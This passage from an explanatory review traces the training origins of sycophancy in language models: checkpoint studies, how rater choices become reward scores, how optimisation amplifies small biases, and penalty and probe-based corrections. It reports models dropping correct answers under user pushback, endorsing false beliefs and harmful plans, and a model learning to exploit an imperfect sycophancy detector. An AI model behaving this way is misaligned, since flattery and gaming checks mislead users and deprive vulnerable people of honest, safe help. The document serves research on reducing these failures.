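Newer studies can test this more directly because some developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests on every major checkpoint of three open models. The pushback test counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test uses Perez's questions, where 50% is neutral. The social test uses the later version of Cheng's method and averages scores for validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing.

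| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
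| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The social scores, which matter most for sensitive conversations, rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of instruction tuning. Validation and indirectness rose sharply at instruction tuning in all three models, while the base models already tended to accept the user's framing. The objection that this method counts deserved kindness as sycophancy applies here too, so part of the rise may be the model becoming polite.

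OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the last training stage, which rewards checkable answers and uses no preference ratings. Yang and colleagues do not explain why.

The results for pushback are less consistent. In Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 13 checkpoints from five model lineages answered multiple-choice questions with and without a user's suggestion. The researchers measured a model's lead, which is how strongly it preferred its own answer to the suggested one:

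lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The "push" is how much the user's suggestion reduces the original answer's lead over the suggested one. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead. A model can therefore look less sycophantic because it has become more confident in its answers, even if the user's opinion affects it just as much.

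All the base models already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training largely preserved this ranking of sources. But when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, including the one Tülu checkpoint that had only been instruction-tuned. DPO then made Tülu less likely to give them up.

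The later checkpoints adopted a wrong answer that the user named in the opening prompt on 12% to 52% of the questions they had been getting right, and on 61% to 100% when the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer. Yao and colleagues argue that much of the older dispute came from confusing these two situations. But this distinction cannot settle the disagreement between Perez and nostalgebraist, because both put the user's opinion in the opening prompt.

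Two newer studies conflict. Yang's base models gave in to pushback more often than their instruction-tuned versions, while Yao's base models mostly kept their answers. The difference may come from the tests, since Yang's team used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals and Yao's used a bare objection. Base models' training data may include many written arguments in which someone concedes to a detailed rebuttal, but neither team tested that explanation.

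The other conflict concerns suggestions in the opening prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer. Four of five base models switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as often as their finished versions did. Yet four of the five families also appear in Yao's study, where base models readily followed suggestions. Gupta's comparison uses raw counts of switches, so a base model that initially got fewer questions right would have fewer correct answers to switch from.

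The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched about one and a half times as often as the finished one. Its developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues say this may have contributed to the difference, but they could not test it. If they are right, a base model may already have learned some assistant behaviour from its pretraining data.

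### Why the recipe matters

Preference training can still have a large effect. Blank and colleagues used 11 different objections to challenge models' correct answers to 1,000 factual questions. OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO, while Tülu 3's rate fell slightly. Yang's pushback test also showed a rise for OLMo 3, though a much smaller one, and a drop for Tülu 3.

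The increase in OLMo 3 came mainly from the pairs written by one large and one small model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections as the small one. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's replies, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Hardly any of the data contained a user correcting a fact, and the researchers found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement. So developers can pass on sycophancy by choosing certain models to write the data, even when each reply looks harmless.

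The effect of training after pretraining also depends on model size. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The full set of later training stages sometimes made small models easier to talk out of a correct answer, but usually made large ones harder to persuade, mainly by making them favour the correct answer more strongly to begin with. The study tested facts that the models knew, so the result is less reassuring about a user's view of their own life, where there may be no known answer.

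Language models seem to acquire the capacity for sycophancy during pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a usable pattern of internal activity that separates sycophantic text from its opposite within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. Adding this early pattern to the finished assistant still made its replies more sycophantic. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model to write many characters and later training selects among them. It does not show that the base model is sycophantic by default, just as the similar pattern they found for evil does not show that the model is evil.

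### What instruction tuning can and cannot explain

The "relevance" half of the common explanation is fairly well supported, and it fits the RAND results, in which models often gave direct answers to risky questions that looked factual. Answering remains the default where later safety training has not taught an exception, though this is an inference, because none of the checkpoint studies was designed to test conversations about suicide.

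In the three models that Yang's team followed, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The team also scored the training data for internal model activity associated with sycophancy. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all instruction data. These scores suggest that instruction data contributes to sycophancy, but the team did not test this by retraining the models without those datasets.

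Even so, instruction tuning does not explain why models would favor a pleasing answer over an honest one, because it raises the probability of whatever reply the example contains without comparing it with one the user might like less. If the examples are agreeable, the model becomes agreeable. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, leading commercial models wrote a sizeable share of the instruction data for these open models, and those commercial models had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears at instruction tuning may therefore have started with people rating an earlier model's replies.

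## What human raters reward

Preference-based fine-tuning uses data that record which of two replies a rater picked, but not why. Anything that regularly influences that choice, including a liking for agreement, therefore becomes part of the score that later training pushes the chatbot to raise.

### How choices become a score

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every reply a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater picking reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

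P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. During training, developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Solving the formula for the difference shows what a given split of choices teaches the model, where p is the share of choices that go to A:

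r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters compare two replies to the student who failed the exam and wants to drop their friends. One reply validates the plan, while the other responds kindly to the student's shame and points them to the exam rules and a trusted friend. If raters choose the validating reply in 62% of comparisons, the learned reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The gap would be zero for an even split, 1.10 for a 75% majority and 2.20 for a 90% majority.

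Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reply gets a high score when raters prefer it to the alternatives they saw, so a choice between two poor replies still trains the reward model to favour one of them. A rater who picks a validating reply because it is better written raises its score exactly as much as one who picks it for the validation.

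The same logic applies to groups of replies, where the reward gap is the average score of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that this gap can favour a different side from a simple count of votes. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of replies, each with one that agrees and one that corrects. In nine pairs, 60% of raters pick the agreeing reply, and in the tenth, 99% pick the correcting one. The agreeing replies win 54% of the votes, yet the average gap is about −0.09, which favours correction. So if raters reliably recognise the worst replies, their strong rejection of those replies can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

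### Agreement and truth in factual answers

Much of the later work on whether raters reward agreement builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues first gave four tasks to five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

In the feedback task, the assistants commented more positively on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negatively when the user disliked it. In another task, the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer at the start but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for Llama 2). The last task used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. When the user named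 the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed the poem under that name without correcting the mistake.

All five assistants are now obsolete. But they came from three companies that had all trained on human feedback, which led Sharma and colleagues to examine the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the human choice from those features:

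P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference split into named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

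No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, half the gap in the student example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, but this analysis cannot show which raters would choose when the truth conflicts with the user's beliefs.

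Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic reply convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that an earlier preference model scored highest.

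The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure is a weak measure of how much the model favoured agreement, because the bare correction explained nothing and a preference for fuller answers could account for much of the result. In a fairer comparison, the explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

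Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic reply with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken belief themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from persuasive writing and missing knowledge than from a wish to hear their own views confirmed.

The preference model's scores also reflect AI judgements, because Claude 2's developers used human judgements for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. The human raters therefore did not decide when an answer might be dangerous.

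Shapira and colleagues later measured the reward gap in several publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 replies and correct it in another 64, then compared the two sets' average scores.

The reward models scored agreeing replies above truthful ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an answer, and it was similar across question sets and types of reward model. The paper proves that light optimisation makes agreement more common on prompts where agreeing replies score higher, and less common where they score lower.

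The figure ignores the size of the gap on each prompt, so a tiny advantage for agreement counts as much as a large one. The replies were also written to specification, and a chatbot's ordinary replies may mix agreement and correction more than these did.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like a reply that seems supportive of the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception and pick the reply that sounds right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies.

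### Preferences in personal advice

Raters have no correct answer to check a response against when the message is about a marriage or a friendship. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work on social sycophancy to 11 models, including GPT-5, and looked for the source of the sycophancy in preference data.

On the advice questions, emotional validation averaged 72% and acceptance of the user's framing averaged 88%, both close to the earlier averages. The models avoided giving clear guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people.

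A separate test used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and each model then gave a verdict on both versions. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

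This test partly avoids the objection that the method penalises deserved kindness. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it the clearest sign of excessive accommodation among the four dimensions, because siding with both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgements.

Cheng's team examined whether models could learn these habits from preference data. They compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 advice questions from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, and did the same for 10,000 random pairs from hh-rlhf.

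| Behaviour | Advice questions: preferred | Advice questions: rejected | hh-rlhf: preferred | hh-rlhf: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoiding clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences for validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. For the advice questions, if the two replies in a pair were independent, the validating reply would win about 55% of the pairs in which only one reply validates, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.22. Replies to the same question are probably similar, which would make the true win rate somewhat higher. Even so, the preferred replies in these datasets validate much less often than the finished models do, so copying them could not by itself produce a 72% rate. Another cause must contribute, such as the instruction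 data or strong optimisation towards a small difference in score.

Cheng and colleagues found that raters had no significant preference between replies that accepted the user's framing and replies that challenged it. When someone is in despair, framing may matter more than the other dimensions, since a good reply would gently question a statement like "I'm a burden to everyone." Base models already tend to accept the user's framing, so ratings that favor neither kind of reply would leave that tendency in place.

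Yang and colleagues found a similar lean when they measured activity associated with sycophancy inside three open models. In the preference data for all three, the preferred replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones. Whether people are responsible is less clear, because no person chose between the replies in nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, and a language model also produced UltraFeedback's rankings. In the team's preliminary check of a separate collection, Stanford Human Preferences, it scored lower than both the instruction data and the preference data of every model. Some of the lean that researchers attribute to human taste may come from how developers build their datasets.

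### When people prefer the reply that harms them

A preference for validation would be harmless if validating replies also served people best. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether they do in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict. One experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other (801 people) varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it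 for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version in points on those scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied style | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
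| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat gives the most realistic estimates, which are also the smallest. Sycophancy there made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies more highly and trusted the chatbot more. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had seen the non-sycophantic version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen the sycophantic one.

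Training on these quality ratings would favour the replies that left people less willing to repair their relationships. Having the affected person do the rating would not solve the problem, because the participants in the live chat were already rating advice about their own conflicts.

The warmer style had no significant effect on how people judged the conflict or rated the reply's quality. They rewarded the endorsement, which suggests that a warm reply can disagree without losing the benefit of its warmth. They rated the reply higher when they believed a person had written it, but this belief did not change the reply's influence on their judgement.

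The comparison has an important limit for conversations about suicide. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the user had done, and people may dislike disapproval more than they like endorsement. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition to separate the two effects, because participants often read neutral replies as implicit approval. A good reply to someone in crisis acknowledges their pain and asks about their safety without telling them they are in the wrong, and people might rate it quite well.

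The experiments also measured people's intentions right after the exchange, not what they did in the following weeks. Participants rated a single reply or conversation on a scale, but reward models usually learn from choices between two replies, so these effects do not convert directly into a difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model.

The same article also tested 11 models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions and found that the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. The statements covered 20 categories, including self-harm, deception and irresponsibility, so the 47% is not a rate for self-harm alone.

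### Rating a conversation about suicide

None of these six studies measured how people or reward models rate replies to someone who may be suicidal, so applying their findings to such conversations is an inference. The nearest evidence is that general chatbots, when asked to rate replies to suicidal patients, tend to score them too highly, but these chatbots are not reward models.

In ordinary rating, the rater also lacks much of the information a clinician would want and usually cannot question the person at risk. In the student's case, a rater who reads only the last message sees a short writing task. A friendly text about being busy until summer completes the task, while a reply that asks about the shame may look evasive. The student's earlier messages about being a burden would change that judgement, but only if the rater saw them and connected them to the request.

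An invented example shows how missing context can affect the score. Suppose a third of raters notice the risk, and 90% of them prefer the reply that asks how the student is coping. Only 25% of the other raters prefer it. That reply then wins about 47% of comparisons overall, so the reward model learns to score it about 0.13 lower than the reply that writes the text. This can happen even if raters have no taste for flattery, because those who miss the risk judge the request only by its wording.

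Raters also judge a reply right after reading it, so they never learn whether the student met a friend that week or stopped answering the phone. A rating of a single reply can't reward following up later. Cheng and colleagues note that even in advice about everyday problems, it is hard to tell from one exchange whether a model affirms its users too much. A reply that accepts someone's hopelessness can seem compassionate the first time, and the harm may appear only when the model repeats it over weeks.

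Raters also see few of these conversations unless developers seek them out. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a random sample of 100,000 messages would include about 50 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A reward model trained on such a sample would score replies in a crisis mostly by generalising from what raters liked on other subjects, such as recipes, code and relationship advice.

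Raters' bias may favour caution in some conversations and compliance in others. When a message mentions suicide openly, many raters would probably choose a cautious reply, and some might prefer a stock referral to a reply that engages with the person. When the risk is implicit, the same raters might choose the reply that does what the user asked. This would fit how current models behave, but instruction tuning and safety training could produce the same behaviour, so raters are not necessarily the cause.

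Clinicians can offer expertise that crowdworkers lack, but they still judge a written conversation without knowing what happened next. OpenAI's review also found that they do not always agree on which replies are desirable.

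## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in the ratings

If 62% of raters choose the reply that validates the student's plan to drop their friends, the reward model learns to score that reply about 0.49 higher than the alternative. The chatbot changes only when developers train it to earn higher scores, and this training can make it give the validating reply almost every time, even though only a mild majority of raters preferred it.

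### The objective and its solution

Developers do not simply maximise the score, because a reward model is accurate only on replies similar to the ones that raters compared. They also penalise the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as, which is usually the instruction-tuned one. For each prompt x, the training looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

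Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the chatbot's replies, and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and is zero if they are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the chatbot moves further towards high-scoring replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty also keeps the replies varied, since a model trained only to maximise the score could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

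This problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Each reply's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(βr) and divided by Z, the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's replies. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Two replies with the same score get the same multiplier, regardless of why they received that score. A reply that the starting model would never write still has a probability of zero.

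In practice, developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot slightly. This cycle repeats many times. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO comes close to the exact solution only if it runs nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

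Let g(x, y) measure any behaviour in a reply, for example 1 if the reply validates the student's plan and 0 if it does not. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the exact change that training produces in the average of g:

average g after training − average g before = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's replies. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that replies showing more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights exp(βr). This can happen even if raters do not like the behaviour itself, as long as it tends to come with something they do like, such as good writing.

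For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the theorem reduces to

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate, m₁ is the average weight of the replies that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. Suppose the starting model validates the student's plan 30% of the time, every validating reply scores 0.49, and every other reply scores 0. At β = 1, m₁ is e^0.49, or 1.63, and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.3 × 1.63 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.19. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.63 / 1.19, or 0.11, so the chatbot now validates the plan about 41% of the time.

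Multiplying the starting odds of validation by e^(0.49β) gives the same answer more quickly. The table shows the results for three starting rates.

| Starting rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 30% | 41% | 65% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 62% | 81% | 92% | 99% |

A model that starts out giving the higher-scoring kind of reply 50% of the time gives it 62% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters. More optimisation pressure pushes the share well above that, because the objective always rewards that kind of reply, even though the raters chose it only 62% of the time.

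This could help explain why finished models validated the user in 72% of their answers, even though the preference data that Cheng's team examined favoured validating replies only slightly, with a reward gap of about 0.22. Under the formula, a model that started at 35% would reach 72% at a β of about 7. That shows only that a small bias could, in principle, produce such a rise. But in the three open models that Yang and colleagues followed, validation had already risen sharply at instruction tuning, before any preference training.

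It is also unclear which column of the table applies to real chatbots. Shapira and colleagues used values of β from 1 to 100 in their calculations, and commercial developers rarely publish enough to place their models on that scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an audit framework for distortions in ratings, derives the same exponential multiplier and states that nobody has yet measured the effect's size in real RLHF systems.

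### Settled answers barely move

Training has little effect on a model that already has a firm answer, as in the top row of the table. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a model that starts at 30%, but only 0.001 for one that starts at 0.1%. If a model almost never agrees that the earth is flat, training has very few agreeing replies to make more probable. But even this model reaches 12% at β = 10.

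Questions about a person's life seldom have such a settled answer. A starting model may write many different replies to the student, some validating the plan, some questioning it and some doing neither. A bias in the scores can therefore change the mix of replies far more.

An answer that is settled when the question is asked alone can become unsettled once a user objects, because p is the rate for the whole prompt, including everything the user has said. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, later training increased a model's lead for its preferred answer by a factor of roughly two to twenty. That lead protected the model's firmest answers when a user suggested a wrong answer before the model had replied, but often did not when the suggestion came after the reply. In that case, all the later OLMo 2 checkpoints gave up every one of their firmest answers, the finished Mistral and Llama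 3.1 models gave up nearly all of theirs, and the finished Qwen 2.5 model gave up about a quarter.

### Rare replies can reverse the direction

In the worked example, all replies of the same kind had the same score. Real scores vary within each kind, and exp(βr) grows so quickly with r that, when β is large, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh all the others combined.

Suppose again that validating replies all score 0.49 and most others score 0, but this time 2% of the non-validating replies are excellent. They are kind about the student's shame, correct the exam rules and ask what makes seeing the friends so hard. Each scores 2, so raters would choose it over a validating reply about 82% of the time. Validating replies still score 0.45 higher on average.

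At β = 1, training raises validation from 30% to 38%, much as before. At β = 3, each excellent reply has a weight of about 403, compared with 4.3 for a validating reply, and validation falls to 17%. At β = 5, it falls to about 1%. Shapira and colleagues use a similar two-score example to prove that such reversals are possible, and they found uneven score distributions in the real reward models they examined.

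Heavy training can also increase validation where light training reduces it. This happens if correcting replies score higher on average but a few validating ones score extremely high. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when optimisation is light. A developer who plans to optimise heavily would also need to check the highest-scoring replies of each kind.

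### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Here N plays the part of β. The exact change in a behaviour is

N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

where U is a reply's rank among the starting model's replies, from 0 for the lowest-scoring to 1 for the highest.

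If every validating reply outscores every non-validating one, the user sees a validating reply whenever at least one of the N replies validates. For the model that validates 30% of the time, the chance of this is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for two replies, 76% for four and 94% for eight.

Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 would produce the same result as a gap of 0.49 if the scores of the two kinds of reply never overlapped. Overlap makes the effect much smaller. If the validating reply scored higher in only 62% of mixed pairs, picking the higher-scoring of two replies would raise validation from 30% to 35% instead of 51%.

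Shapira and colleagues tested their theory with best-of-N selection. They split their factual questions by whether the reward gap favoured endorsing the user's mistake or correcting it. A different language model then wrote N new replies to each question, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the gap favoured endorsing the mistake and fell on those where it favoured correcting it.

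This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's replies predicts how selection will affect another model's replies. It is weaker evidence about agreement itself, because the instructions used to produce the two sets of replies may have changed their style as well as their stance, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. They acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

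They also compared an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with a PPO-trained version, which was more sycophantic across the full set of questions. That result is harder to interpret because agreeing replies scored higher on only about 30% to 40% of prompts. Whether sycophancy rises or falls overall therefore depends on how much the model's replies change on each prompt, and on whether the reward used in PPO had the same biases.

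### The smallest penalty that prevents the increase

Since the increase comes from the higher scores of agreeing replies, developers could cancel it by subtracting something from those scores. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much to subtract. They looked for the chatbot closest to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, again measured by KL divergence, among those that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the starting model does. The solution is ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

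corrected reward = r(x, y) − λA(x, y)

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. The penalty λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by e^(−βλ). To keep the starting rate, the two kinds of reply must end up with the same average weight:

m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the student example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.49β), so λ equals the reward gap of 0.49 at every β. Subtracting it brings validation back to 30%. In the example with the rare excellent replies, the right penalty depends on β. It is about 0.37 at β = 1 and zero at β = 3, where those replies already make training reduce agreement.

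The correction keeps the scores within each kind of reply in their original order. Among validating replies, clearer ones still score higher than muddled ones, so the chatbot keeps most of what it learned from the ratings about good answers. But the correction is designed only to stop this stage from adding sycophancy. If instruction tuning has already produced a model that validates too much, the penalty only returns it to that level.

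Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement steady, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

### An earlier test of a penalty

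Shapira's team did not train a chatbot with their correction. The closest test is an earlier one by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from the reward model's internal activity. The probe was trained on about 400 labelled examples and classified 94% of the test examples correctly. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighted so that the original reward still counted for more.

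In the test, OpenChat-3.5, an open chatbot, commented on the same poems for users who claimed to like them, users who claimed to dislike them and users who gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive than the one for users who gave no opinion. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often this happened when users claimed to like the poem than when they claimed to dislike it.

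In a test on 300 poems, choosing the best of up to 32 comments by the reward model UltraRM's original reward increased sycophancy, while choosing by the penalised reward reduced it. With another reward model, Starling-RM, the original reward reduced sycophancy on a set of 100 poems, and the penalty reduced it further.

The Starling result shows that not every reward model favours agreement. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may lack the bias because language models, not people, supplied its preference data, or because it was too small to learn the bias. Selection and training with the same reward model can also give different results. Best-of-N selection with Starling-RM made the OpenChat model less sycophantic. But Starling-LM, a chatbot that its developers made by training OpenChat against Starling-RM with reinforcement learning, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat.

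### What an agreement detector would need to recognise

A penalty for sycophancy works only if the detector identifies sycophancy accurately. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it classified any agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the earth is round. They added examples with a known answer and counted agreement as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong. A detector therefore has to determine both whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it.

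The exam rules state whether the student can make a third attempt, but no rule covers whether dropping the friends is a mistake, so someone would have to decide which replies count as failures before a detector could learn to spot them. A detector could also confuse replies with similar wording. "It makes sense that you feel ashamed" acknowledges a feeling, while "It makes sense to stop seeing them" endorses a harmful plan. Penalising both would push the chatbot towards the cold replies that Pulipaka's team call the paternalism trap.

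Shapira and colleagues point out that people often imply a belief through tone or choice of details, so a neutral reply is hard to tell from a mild endorsement. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector will learn to exploit its errors. If the detector catches open approval but misses silent compliance, a chatbot can avoid the penalty by writing the student's message to the friends without comment. Papadatos and Freedman note that other researchers have found probes brittle, so a probe that works on poems may fail in a conversation about despair.

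### Training directly on pairs of replies

Direct preference optimisation does without a reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective. They took the exact solution and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

In other words, any chatbot implies a set of scores. A reply's score depends on how much more probable the chatbot makes it than the starting model did. The constant contains the awkward quantity Z, but it is the same for both replies in a pair and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the quantity that DPO minimises, averaged over all the pairs:

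−log σ( (1/β) × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

β here has the same meaning as in the rest of this section. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β in this section's notation, so a small β in a DPO recipe means strong optimisation.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO reaches the same solution as RLHF. If raters choose the validating reply in 62% of pairs, the best fit sets the bracket to 0.49β. The chatbot that started at 30% again reaches 41% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 5. Training is much simpler without a reward model, but it still enlarges the raters' bias.

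Real DPO training often departs from this ideal because developers reuse pairs that other models wrote. OLMo 3, which gave in to objections far more often after DPO, is an example. Blank and colleagues found that its preference data did not reward agreement, contrary to what Shapira's account of biased ratings would suggest. About 6% of the preferred replies and about 6% of the rejected ones agreed with a stance in the prompt. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

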